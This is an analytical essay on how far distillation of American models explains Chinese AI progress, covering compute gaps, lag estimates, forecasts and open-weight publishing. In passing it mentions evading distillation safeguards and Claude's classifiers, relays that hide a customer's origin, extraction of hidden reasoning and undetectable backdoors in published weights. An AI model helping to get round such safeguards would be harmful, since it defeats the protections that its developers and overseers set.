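On 26 November Reuters reported that Moonshot had turned to distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI and Anthropic were shutting it out (Constantin (2026), *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). In the same report, two people said that Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 (The Business Times (2026), *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). One of them blamed this partly on American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If that's right, Z.ai had been counting on American outputs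 for its next flagship. But only one unnamed person gave this explanation, and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

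## How much of their progress does distillation explain?

Distillation has probably saved Chinese developers a few months, mostly by giving them a start on kinds of task that were new to them. Without it, they would probably still be fairly close behind the American labs. Nobody outside the companies can test this directly, because that would require training a flagship model twice, with and without American models' outputs, and comparing the results.

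Published answers differ widely. The American security agencies call distillation the "core" of the six accused companies' strategy. Anthropic attributes a significant part of their advances to it, and says it can deliver powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently. The two people familiar with Chinese developers who spoke to Reuters consider it one factor among several. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and worked on Olmo 3, an American open-weight model, thinks its contribution is shrinking.

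People disagree partly because the question can mean either how much of a model's skill came from distillation or how much distillation shortened its developer's lag behind the frontier. The second matters more for the spread of hacking ability. A Chinese model may have got much of its skill at office software from Claude's answers, even though its developer could have reached the same level a month later by paying people to write examples. In that case, distillation shortened the lag by only a month.

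### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and OpenAI spent even more. Something must be making up for the difference, and Epoch considers three candidates: inventing better methods, copying other companies' methods, and training on the outputs of other companies' models. It asks whether each one helps companies with less compute more than those with more, since one that helps both equally wouldn't narrow the gap.

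Epoch doubts that having less compute makes AI companies more innovative. A shortage does push them to use compute more efficiently, and smaller training runs make it less risky to try unusual ideas. But researchers need compute to test ideas, and most of AI companies' compute goes to experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Two major advances came from companies with plenty of compute: Google developed the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and OpenAI developed reasoning models.

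Copying methods is faster than inventing them. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, using limited public information. Several companies released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of o1's compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess. Even a company that understood a rival's method on release day might need three months for a new training run. American companies can also learn methods from Chinese papers.

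Distillation is the only one of the three that Epoch thinks clearly favours the poorer company. Distilling R1 into small Qwen models saved several times the initial training compute on one science test and multiple orders of magnitude on a maths test. Such varied savings suggest that the distilled models are good mainly at what the tests cover, so Epoch looked for cases in which a model kept a broad range of skills. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

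From this Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can save several-fold compute, which narrows a tenfold gap but probably doesn't close it.

A rough calculation shows what that could mean in months. Suppose a Chinese developer's effective compute, as a share of its American rival's, is

E = C × a × d

where C is its share of actual compute, a is the relative efficiency of its methods and d is the saving from distillation. With C = 0.1, a = 1 and d = 3, E is 0.3. If effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor g each year, the lag is

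12 × log(1/E) / log(g) months

If g = 10, that gives 6.3 months with distillation and 12 without, so a threefold saving accounts for almost six months. It accounts for about eight months if g = 5 and about four and a half if g = 20. These values of g are only illustrative, and nobody has measured d for a Chinese flagship model.

The true saving is probably smaller. Most of Epoch's examples involve small student models learning from much larger teachers, and OpenAI had full access to the models it was shrinking. Kimi K3, by contrast, has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot had at most the text Claude produced. Lambert wrote in Interconnects in February 2026 that distillation was not a crucial factor in Chinese developers' post-training, and that its effect on the lag would be hard to measure.

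### From exchanges to tokens

Anthropic counts exchanges, but the amount of training data also depends on their length. Lambert guesses that each exchange was 10,000 to 25,000 tokens long. The table applies that guess to Anthropic's February figures and to its September figures for Moonshot (reported by Constantin) and Alibaba (reported by ThePrint).

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Tokens |
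|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (February) | over 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot (February) | over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax (February) | over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Moonshot (September) | over 23 million | 230 to 575 billion |
| Alibaba (September) | over 151 million | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion |

Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, rounding its count down to 10 million exchanges and assuming 10,000 tokens each. That would be 25 times the roughly 4 billion tokens DeepSeek used to distill R1 (800,000 samples of about 5,000 tokens each). Lambert notes that Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens and says a set ten times larger would be very reasonable. He thinks the February totals for MiniMax and Moonshot were enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

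He dismisses DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as a small experiment, probably by a small team, with a negligible effect on the company's next model. That is less clear when the data is measured in tokens, because the top of the range almost equals the R1 data. But DeepSeek had less than a fifth as many exchanges as R1 samples, and some were used only to grade answers or rewrite politically sensitive ones, so they were probably short. The R1 data was also used to train small models that were new to long reasoning, and a flagship model that can already reason would gain less from the same amount.

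The large totals also likely overstate the amount of distinct data. A coding agent usually resends its whole history with each request, so a count of all tokens may include the same file dozens of times. If nine-tenths of MiniMax's 130 billion tokens were repeats, the remaining 13 billion would still be three times the R1 data. The quantity of data probably didn't limit any company in the table except DeepSeek.

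The quality of the training data could have limited how much Chinese developers gained from distillation. Lambert says that answers are very hard to train on without the reasoning behind them, which closed developers now hide. OpenAI said in September that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning, but there is no public figure for how much they got.

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed live conversations with their own customers to Claude and trained on its replies. If so, they had solved a problem that Lambert considers harder than getting good answers, which is getting good questions. (It also means that some of this traffic was simply keeping a chatbot's customers happy.)

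### Where the answers enter training

In August 2026 the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that distillation was becoming more important because it now happened during reinforcement learning. Lambert replied in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that this was wrong. He wrote that Chinese developers can't afford to use the strongest American models that way, and that grading by another model is messy and wouldn't help much. He thinks DeepSeek's grading requests to Claude were too few to have had a substantial effect.

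In his account, developers use outputs from American models near the start of post-training. The developer fine-tunes its model on high-quality answers to something like a million prompts, which gives the model its first habits of reasoning. This is also why some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude. The developer then has its own model generate more examples and trains it on the good ones. After that, the model goes through extensive reinforcement learning. Most of the compute at this stage goes to generating the model's own attempts, which Claude's attempts can't replace.

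Developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, so Lambert thinks the first step contributes a smaller share of final performance than it used to. He adds that the best teacher may be an open-weight model, in which case a developer doesn't need Claude or GPT.

The evidence suggests that distillation explains more of the progress of small models than of large ones. Fine-tuning did more than reinforcement learning for Xiaomi's small Qwen model, but DeepSeek's full-sized R1-Zero did not need a teacher model. Lambert's view therefore looks right for flagships, but less so for the small models that many companies build from them.

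He makes an exception for subjects that are new to a developer and in which American companies are far ahead. His example is a physics benchmark, where a first set of answers from an American model would be very useful. Building browser exploits seems to be another such subject, so American transcripts would be especially valuable there, but American models refuse to write them.

### What if the supply stopped?

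Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argued in June 2026 that losing access to American models would not be a major setback for Chinese developers. Reinforcement learning needs a model to succeed at least occasionally, and examples from a stronger model help it reach its first successes. A developer without those examples can have its model make many attempts, train it on the best ones and repeat. This wastes some compute, but it works. Millidge thinks the usual bottlenecks are problems such as building varied practice tasks that a model can't cheat on, which training on Claude's answers doesn't solve.

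He also points out that American companies buy similar data, in the form of worked solutions from doctors, mathematicians and other experts, through firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor. China has plenty of experts who could do the same work, and he suspects that its developers use American models mainly because the models cost much less than people.

Kevin Xu visited most of China's leading AI companies and reported in his newsletter, Interconnected, that no full-fledged industry of this kind exists there. One team had tried Chinese data vendors but gave up because the quality was poor. So the replacement Millidge has in mind would take time to build. Xu expects it to appear if there is demand, because the business is easy to enter and far simpler than making advanced chipmaking machines. He calls the end of distillation "a temporary setback" for the companies that rely on it.

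Xu thinks those companies are mostly independent startups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, because companies like Alibaba and Xiaomi can draw on data from their other businesses. When he wrote, Anthropic had not publicly accused any big technology group, but it has since attributed the largest known distillation campaign against its models to Alibaba. Big companies may still need distillation less than startups do, but Alibaba evidently found it worthwhile.

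### The case for a larger role

The Chinese companies' behaviour is the best argument that distillation matters a lot. If Anthropic's figures are right, Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day through accounts that broke Anthropic's rules. Companies don't usually risk American sanctions for a small benefit. When OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy, Moonshot reportedly looked for other American models to distil.

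The shortage of good teacher models also seems to have slowed Chinese developers. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed the company's work, and such safeguards may also have contributed to the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Neither case is a controlled experiment, but they are the nearest thing to one, and they count against Millidge's view that cutting off distillation would do little harm.

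Lambert's argument about shares may also understate how much distillation helps a model start learning. If a few thousand transcripts from American models took a model from almost never solving a kind of task to solving it occasionally, reinforcement learning could then raise its success rate further, and would probably add more to the final score than the transcripts did. But without the transcripts, the developer would have needed another way to get the model to those first successes.

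The benefits of distillation can also accumulate. Wildeford points out in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that AI systems increasingly do AI research, so a better model helps its developer build the next one. Chinese developers also distil from one another, according to Millidge, and anyone can build on published weights. A company that has never opened a Claude account may therefore have learned from Claude indirectly, and counting exchanges with Claude would miss this.

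Distillation also weakens government restrictions on chip sales. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because one expensive query could be used repeatedly, AsiaOne reports. A Chinese company can get the results of an American company's research and training by paying only for the model's answers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, therefore argues in *AI Distillation Attacks* that measures against distillation would help export controls have their maximum effect.

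The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), another American think tank, brought much of this together in an October 2026 report, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. It counts at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts across Anthropic's accusations from February and June. It also describes how "transfer stations", relays that hide a customer's origin, help answers from American models reach Chinese models, and how parts of the Chinese state can then reuse those Chinese models.

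SCSP compares these campaigns with Epoch's index of general AI ability. It estimates that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 26 points in September 2023 and by only three in January 2025, when R1 came out. The lead had widened to nine points by November 2025. A later comparison puts Kimi K3 five points behind Claude Fable 5.

These figures are only loosely consistent with a large role for distillation. The gap had nearly closed by January 2025, but the security agencies trace the big campaigns back only to "at least late 2024". The gap then tripled during 2025, when the agencies say DeepSeek was distilling a dozen American models. It did narrow again in 2026 as the alleged volume of distillation grew. SCSP itself warns that "Convergence does not establish causation" and accepts that Chinese engineers have made genuine advances.

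These arguments suggest that distillation matters, but they are weaker evidence that Chinese progress would stop without it. Before new American chip rules threatened a longer delay, Z.ai still hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, according to The Business Times. In the meantime it released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs like models with two to three trillion weights.

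### Engineering, people and chips

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that distillation campaigns "do not fully explain the progress" of Chinese developers (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). He pointed to their published research on getting more out of limited compute. Chinese developers rely heavily on designs that use only some of a model's weights for each token. DeepSeek found a way for a model to refer back to earlier text using less compute, which Z.ai adopted, and Moonshot developed another that handles up to a million tokens. Moonshot also built Kimi K2 Thinking to run with its weights compressed to half a byte each.

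Claude's answers contain none of these designs, so distillation can't account for them. The designs probably matter for hacking in particular, because an agent breaking into a network has to keep track of a very long record of commands and results. Reducing the cost of processing long texts reduces the cost of running and training such an agent.

However, Epoch's objection about efficiency applies here. Chinese developers publish much of this work, so American companies can use it too. It therefore explains why Chinese models are good and cheap better than it explains how their developers keep up with American companies on a tenth of the compute.

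Talent has a similar problem as an explanation, because both countries benefit from Chinese researchers. These researchers are numerous and very good, and Chan notes that they made up as much as half of those represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. But Epoch points out that the vast majority of those who go to American institutions stay there. Talent does help explain why the gap isn't wider, since a company with mediocre engineers couldn't do much with either chips or Claude's answers.

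Xiaomi is a useful case because it isn't among the six companies that the American agencies accused, and no one else has publicly accused it either. It reports that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored about 50% higher on ExploitBench, a test of writing browser exploits, than Kimi K3 did in July. The White House has accused Kimi's developer of copying Fable. MiMo may be the newer model, and the test conditions may have differed. It may also have learned from other Chinese models that had learned from Claude.

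Chips probably explain more than any of these. The Information reported that Nvidia chips in foreign data centres were decisive for the development of Kimi K3, according to the German site KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). This is consistent with the tenfold gap, because a company can have far less compute than Anthropic and still need a lot of it.

People familiar with Moonshot expect the loss of all its overseas computing to lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. Safeguards against distillation also slowed its work, according to the same reporting, which doesn't estimate by how much. Moonshot could switch from Claude to Google's and Meta's models, but it has had to look for computing capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. These forecasts are anonymous, and a company hurt by chip rules has some reason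 to stress the damage. Still, they suggest that Moonshot would find it harder to replace its chips than the models it distills.

Distillation and compute are also partly substitutes. Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute, and says it is much easier to get around a ban on using a model than to smuggle tens of thousands of chips. The chip shortage is therefore one reason Chinese developers distil so much. Because the factors in the formula above multiply one another, it makes little sense to attribute 30%, or any other percentage, of Chinese progress to distillation.

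### Did Kimi K3.1 Pro learn from Fable?

Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new cyber ranges, although Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to vetted organizations. At first sight, this suggests that Moonshot reached that level without distillation. One of Epoch's caveats about distillation was that American companies could make it harder by keeping their best models for selected customers, and this looks like a case where a Chinese company caught up despite such a restriction.

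But Anthropic had been selling the same underlying model to the public, as Fable 5, for almost four months before K3.1 Pro came out. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to affect Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 but could help later models. Fable's answers would have been useful in the extra post-training that turned K3 into K3.1 Pro.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports one case of illicit distillation involving Fable or Mythos-class models. All the other cases of misuse in the report involved weaker Claude models.

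If Moonshot did train on Fable's outputs, it would mostly have collected ordinary programming and agent work, because Fable has safeguards against hacking requests. That data might have been enough for its model to do well on AISI's ranges, which reward planning and persistence over many steps. Fable would show plenty of both while fixing software. Moonshot could also have developed these skills through its own reinforcement learning, or found ways around Fable's classifiers. The match with Mythos 5 is consistent with all of these explanations.

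Testing K3.1 Pro on browser exploits would help to separate these explanations. If it matched Mythos 5 there too, Moonshot's own training would become a more likely explanation and Fable's ordinary answers a less likely one, because those answers would contain few working exploits. If it did well on networks but poorly on exploits, it may have learned from Fable's ordinary work, or Moonshot may not have trained it to write exploits.

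## Will Chinese developers ever catch up?

Chinese developers probably won't overtake the American frontier in the next few years, but they will very likely keep reaching levels that American models reached some months earlier. Those levels matter more than the ranking for the spread of hacking skill, because an attacker only needs a model good enough to break into the target, and that model may be far from the best.

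### What "never" can mean

The claim that China will never catch up is older than ChatGPT. Axios' *Chinese AI isn't beating the U.S. yet* (2018) cited experts who thought China could come close but would find it hard to catch up completely.

In an early 2026 interview, the newsletter Turing Post asked Nathan Lambert whether open models would ever catch up with closed ones. He said, "There's no reason to think open models will." He argued that resources and talent determine outcomes. In his view, Chinese labs have talent similar to that of OpenAI and Anthropic but much less compute and much less money to buy data.

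In the same interview, Lambert said he expected the best open models to stay six to nine months behind the best closed ones. So even he expects open models to match today's closed models within a year. His claim is also about open models rather than Chinese ones, so it doesn't rule out a Chinese company taking the lead with a closed model.

"Never catch up" can mean at least three things:

| Claim | What would disprove it | Position in December 2026 |
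|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers will never lead | A Chinese model that is the most capable in the world | Still stands |
| They will never close the gap at a given moment | A Chinese model as capable as the best American model of the same day | Stands for general ability, fails on some single tests |
| They will never reach a given level | A Chinese model that does what an American model could do earlier | False for most levels that American models had reached by spring 2026 |

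Kimi K3's results show why single tests are a poor guide to the general gap. According to scaling01, K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. But Moonshot chose the benchmarks, and they included no cyber tests and no serious maths. On a hard maths benchmark that Epoch ran, K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

### How the general gap has moved

Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's index of general ability has been American. The best Chinese model has trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. Recent estimates are near the low end. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January. On 2 December, *Podcast #21* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) put Chinese open models four to six months behind.

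A four-month lag understates the gap in capability. Epoch put the average difference in scores at eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The top score had risen unusually fast, at roughly 24 points a year if it gained eight points in four months. A follower gaining 14 points a year would need almost seven months to make up that difference.

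The gap looks even smaller on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Fortune (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that the American lead shrank from over 300 points in May 2023 to 39 in March 2026. If these points are on Arena's usual scale, people would have preferred the American model about 85% of the time in 2023 and 56% in 2026. But these preferences are weak evidence of how well the models do long technical jobs such as breaking into a network.

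*As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) reported in September that China appeared to be erasing the American lead that year. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile".

Chinese executives have been less confident. At a summit in Beijing in January, Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), said, "The truth may be that the gap is actually widening." According to The Decoder, Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years, but said it lacked advanced chipmaking.

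Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) mentions an analyst who suspected that the executives were lobbying Beijing to let them buy powerful Nvidia chips, which may explain why they sounded gloomy. So far, events haven't matched Tang's remark. The American lead on Epoch's index narrowed again in 2026, and the lag in hacking seems to have narrowed too. But the remark may still prove right, because restrictions on chips and distillation have tightened since then.

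*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), an analysis published on 27 November, said the gap could reach nine months. It cited export controls, Chinese chip systems that are still maturing and the crackdown on distillation. A nine-month gap would be clearly worse for China than today's four to six months, but still well within the range since 2023.

### Six months behind for ever

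Suppose the best American model scores 100 on some scale of ability, and the top score rises by 14 points a year. That is the rate Epoch AI found on its own index after the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. A Chinese developer follows exactly six months behind. With t in years, their scores are

leader = 100 + 14t

follower = 100 + 14(t − 0.5) = 93 + 14t

The follower is always seven points behind. As a made-up example, suppose a model needs 107 points to break into a badly protected company, 114 for a well-run company and 121 for a bank. The table shows how many months each developer takes to reach each score. The last column is for a follower that is short of chips and gains only 10 points a year.

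| Threshold | Leader | Follower gaining 14 points a year | Follower gaining 10 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107 | 6 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| 114 | 12 months | 18 months | 25 months |
| 121 | 18 months | 24 months | 34 months |

The steady follower passes every threshold six months late. The slower follower also passes every threshold, but its delay grows from 11 months to 16. A follower would fail to reach a threshold only if it stopped improving first.

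The example assumes that the targets don't change. That is roughly true of an old hospital server that nobody patches, but less true of a bank that keeps using the newest models to find and fix its own flaws, because the bank's threshold rises too. If it rose by 14 points a year, a follower seven points short would stay seven points short.

Chinese developers have already come close to matching Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. Lambert wrote in late October that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold "by all measures". Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August and published its weights after two weeks of checks with security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If Lambert is right, the delay was about five months.

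"All measures" is too strong, since GLM-5.3 only did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 on Semgrep's bug-finding test. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a more cautious choice. It matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges, and its weights came out seven to eight months after the April announcement. But GLM-5.3 can clearly do some of what caused alarm in the spring. Lambert describes how Epoch used it to build a website that could steal files from any visiting Firefox user's computer.

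### Can a student surpass its teacher?

One argument that Chinese developers will never catch up rests on the limits of distillation. Kevin Xu writes in Interconnected that a distilled student model "can never be more capable than the teacher model". He once suggested to Lambert that allowing some distillation might be a good way to keep a competitor behind.

Xu is roughly right about a model that only imitates one teacher. But reinforcement learning can take a student further, because an exploit that works earns the full reward even if no American model has ever produced one. Millidge (2026) says in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that the real leaps in capability come from this kind of training. A student can also learn from several teachers and combine their strengths.

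Xu says that not every Chinese lab needs distillation, so the ceiling he describes wouldn't apply to all of them. Even if it did, a distilled model could still match the model it learned from, so Chinese labs could build a model as capable as Mythos without ever taking the lead.

Dependence on American work does cause a delay, because nobody can copy a model's answers before they have access to it. Training data may cause a similar delay. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* repeats an off-the-record account from people in Beijing's AI industry, in which an American lab pays about $10 million for a set of expert-labelled data and the vendor promises not to resell it for one or two months. After that, Chinese labs allegedly buy part of the data for $1 million to $2 million and train on it.

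If the story is true, Chinese developers are "a few months behind" partly because they have to wait for the exclusivity to end, buy the data and run the training. Such a lag could last for years without growing, and it has nothing to do with how good the researchers are. AI Proem warns that this isn't the whole explanation, since Moonshot, for example, trained Kimi K2.5 on about 15 trillion additional tokens of text and images.

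### Will the chip shortage widen the gap?

Compute is a better reason to doubt that China will take the lead. Kyle Chan told Congress that if everything came down to compute and the race to human-level AI, the United States would have "the decisive advantage". Anthropic thinks a shortage of compute, rather than of talent, holds Chinese labs back.

The size of the American advantage depends on what one counts. Asialink's *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* puts the US share of the world's AI computing power at about 75% and China's at 15%, a ratio of five to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives a ratio of roughly ten to one. At the Beijing summit, executives said American infrastructure was ten to a hundred times larger than China's.

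Epoch AI guesses that the ratio hasn't changed much, and that this is why the gap in ability hasn't either. But it sees reasons for the ratio to grow. American companies are building data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars and will hold millions of chips, while export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. In April, Epoch therefore thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years. It was less sure about the longer run, since China could smuggle or rent chips and will eventually make better ones.

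China's own chips are improving, but its leading AI developers have never relied mainly on them. Epoch AI looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links many chips into one machine, which helps make up for the weakness of each chip. However, its network has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's equivalent, and common AI software doesn't support Huawei's system as well as Nvidia's. Bandwidth matters a lot for models the size of Kimi K3, which developers must split across many chips that constantly exchange results.

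The formula used earlier to estimate what distillation saves also gives an idea of how much a worse shortage would matter. If g is again the yearly growth factor of effective compute at the frontier, halving the follower's share of compute adds

12 × log(2) / log(g) months

to its lag. That is 3.6 months if g = 10, 5.2 if g = 5 and 2.8 if g = 20. Starting from today's four to six months, one halving would produce a lag of roughly seven to eleven months, close to Ahmed's figure. If the share halved every year and g were 10, the follower would advance at about 70% of the leader's pace, much like the slower follower in the table above.

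If ability rises only with the logarithm of compute, that may also explain why Chinese developers are only months behind despite having a tenth as much. Lambert (2026) expected American companies' resources to give them a more obviously growing lead, and in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* he suggests this relationship as a possible reason that they have not.

Slower releases would also lengthen the lag. If the frontier rises steadily, a model that is L months behind at release is L + 3 months behind three months later. A developer that releases every six months is therefore L + 3 months behind on average, and one that releases every 12 months is L + 6 months behind. People familiar with Moonshot expect its releases to slow by about that much if it loses its overseas computing.

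China has more than one developer, though. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three leading frontier developers with a changing group of dozens of Chinese companies. Suppose three equally good Chinese companies each released a model once a year, four months apart, and each model was L months behind the frontier at release. The best Chinese model would then be only L + 2 months behind on average. Having several developers would help less if the chip shortage also made each new model worse, because L would grow.

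Like RAND, ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* accepts that the best Chinese models may become as good as American ones, but argues that America has an advantage in compute. A country with ten times the compute can run many more copies of an equally good model, which is a large advantage for an economy or an army. It offers much less protection against a criminal group, which may need only a few copies. K3.1 Pro's successful attacks on AISI's ranges cost about $42 each.

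### Will labs that use AI for research pull away?

AI models now help to build their successors, so a lab with better models could improve faster and widen its lead, a process called recursive self-improvement. In the example above, the leader's pace would rise from 14 points a year to 20, then 30, while the follower's stayed at 14.

ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes the view that self-improvement will soon make the American lead grow rapidly. It considers the prediction reasonable but points out that some Chinese developers are pursuing self-improvement too. Compute also matters, because a lab with more chips can run more AI systems as researchers. In April, Epoch AI thought the benefits of self-improvement were perhaps noticeable but not yet "game-changing", and expected them to grow within a few years.

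Lambert doubts that there will be runaway self-improvement. In Interconnects he predicts "lossy self-improvement", in which models become central to research but friction cancels much of the gain. He expects more of the agents' work to be repetitive or wasted as a lab adds agents and compute. In a short forum post, Whitfill also questions whether self-improvement could lock in the American lead, an argument he attributes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

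Chinese labs also have models that can do useful parts of this work, such as writing kernels, the low-level programs that determine how efficiently a chip runs a model. Faster kernels let a lab run more experiments on the same chips, which is especially useful when chips are scarce. In July, scaling01, who is generally sceptical of Chinese claims to have caught up, judged Kimi K3 to be as good as Fable 5 at writing kernels.

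Of the four arguments, this one allows for the largest gap, but there is little sign of it in released models so far. Brand and Lambert's December estimate of four to six months is no longer than the usual lag. That isn't very reassuring, because a lab would use its best models internally for some time before the public saw any result.

Even a rapidly growing American lead wouldn't by itself stop Chinese models from reaching dangerous levels. If the leader in the table gained 28 points a year, it would pass each threshold sooner, but the follower would still pass each one on the same date. The follower would stay below a threshold only if the leader used its advantage to stop it, for instance by cutting off its chips.

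### What about models nobody has released?

Comparisons of released models may miss the real frontier. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports a Chinese speaker's view that American companies probably have more advanced systems internally. In July, scaling01 argued that K3 seemed to have caught up largely because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models. scaling01 wrote that nobody would be talking about catching up if the labs had already released GPT-6 and Fable 5.1.

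OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September makes it possible to test part of this, and the results are mixed. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, ranked about fourth on Artificial Analysis's general index, above Astra. But it was about 20 points behind Astra on a test of scientific work, according to Brand and Lambert. Artificial Analysis then replaced its index with a version that gives more weight to new and difficult uses, and eight closed models ranked above K3.1 Pro. Astra can also break into AISI's Zero Energy range, which K3.1 Pro could not do. People did keep talking about catching up, but scaling01 was right that the American companies had something much stronger in reserve, at least for hacking.

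Counting unreleased models lengthens the lag by the time American companies hold them before release. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement. scaling01 thinks that more thorough safety testing by American labs could add another month. Chinese developers also have their models for some time before release, which offsets part of this. Counting unreleased models therefore adds weeks or perhaps a few months to the lag. It would add more if American companies stopped releasing their best models.

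### Which forecasts have come due?

Few people who predict that Chinese developers will never catch up give a date, so events could disprove their forecasts but not confirm them. Several of these forecasts can still be compared with what has happened so far.

*The State of Chinese AI* (Gwern, 2024) sketched an "extreme bear case" for Chinese AI in reply to people who said that China was just six months behind and would leapfrog the West at any moment. Two years later, China is still about six months behind and has not overtaken the West.

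Another prediction is that a Chinese lab will reach first place on a major general leaderboard. When State of AI last updated its page tracking this prediction, Chinese models were in Arena's top five but had not taken and held first place.

| Forecast | Due | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| China can come close but will find it hard to catch up completely (experts in Axios, 2018) | No date | Holds |
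| Open models stay six to nine months behind (Lambert, February 2026) | No date | Slightly too long for Chinese models, at four to six months |
| American closed labs clearly draw ahead (Lambert in Interconnects, spring 2026) | No date | Not visible in the lag, though the new Artificial Analysis index gives some support |
| Moonshot reaches Mythos Preview's general ability (scaling01, July 2026) | 23 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 7 November to 22 February | Open |
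| Z.ai does the same (scaling01) | 31 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 24 October to 21 April | Open |
| Chinese models pass American ones on the Artificial Analysis index (scaling01) | Late 2027 | Hard to judge, because the index has changed |
| A Chinese company surpasses OpenAI or Anthropic, with less than a 20% chance (Lin in The Decoder) | 2029 to 2031 | Open |

scaling01's forecasts also show how much depends on the choice of test. On the old Artificial Analysis index, the trends had Moonshot overtaking Anthropic in February 2027. On Epoch's index, the trend lines for the two countries never crossed. Even there, Z.ai's score had been rising by 16.2 points a year and OpenAI's by 14.3, so Z.ai would eventually pass OpenAI if both trends continued, though not Anthropic. Such small differences between trends could easily disappear after one or two new models.

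Lambert thinks open models could take the lead only through a fundamental innovation, such as training that costs a hundredth as much or a good way to combine specialist models. He thinks such a discovery is most likely to come from China, because its labs publish their methods and build on one another's models. Epoch doesn't rule out a breakthrough either, though American labs could copy a published one.

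The next useful result will be K3.1 Pro's score on Epoch's index, where scaling01 puts Mythos Preview at about 161. If K3.1 Pro scores that high, Moonshot reached that level in October, before the start of scaling01's 90% interval for reaching it.

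## Why do Chinese developers publish these models, and what limits do they set?

Chinese developers publish their models mainly to win users they would struggle to attract by selling access alone. The limits they set are recent and fairly weak. In August 2026 Z.ai held back a model's weights for two weeks, and in October Moonshot said it had removed hacking material from a model's training data. The Chinese government has considered stricter limits but has so far let the releases continue.

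### What a company gains by giving a model away

OpenAI and Anthropic compete by having the best models and selling access to them. A Chinese developer that did the same would offer foreign customers a somewhat weaker model, running on too few chips, from a company that many of them don't trust with their data.

Publishing the weights helps with trust because a bank in Frankfurt, for example, can run Qwen on its own servers, where Alibaba never sees the bank's data. But *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, explains that nobody can prove from the weights that a model has no backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger). Sequoia doesn't allege that any Chinese model has one. It considers the risk acceptable for many consumer products but not for defence or critical infrastructure.

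Publishing a model also spares its developer much of the cost of serving customers. When an American cloud company hosts GLM-5.3, it uses its own chips, which leaves Z.ai's free for other work. But Z.ai released the model under the MIT licence, which lets others use and sell it without paying, so the cloud company can keep the revenue.

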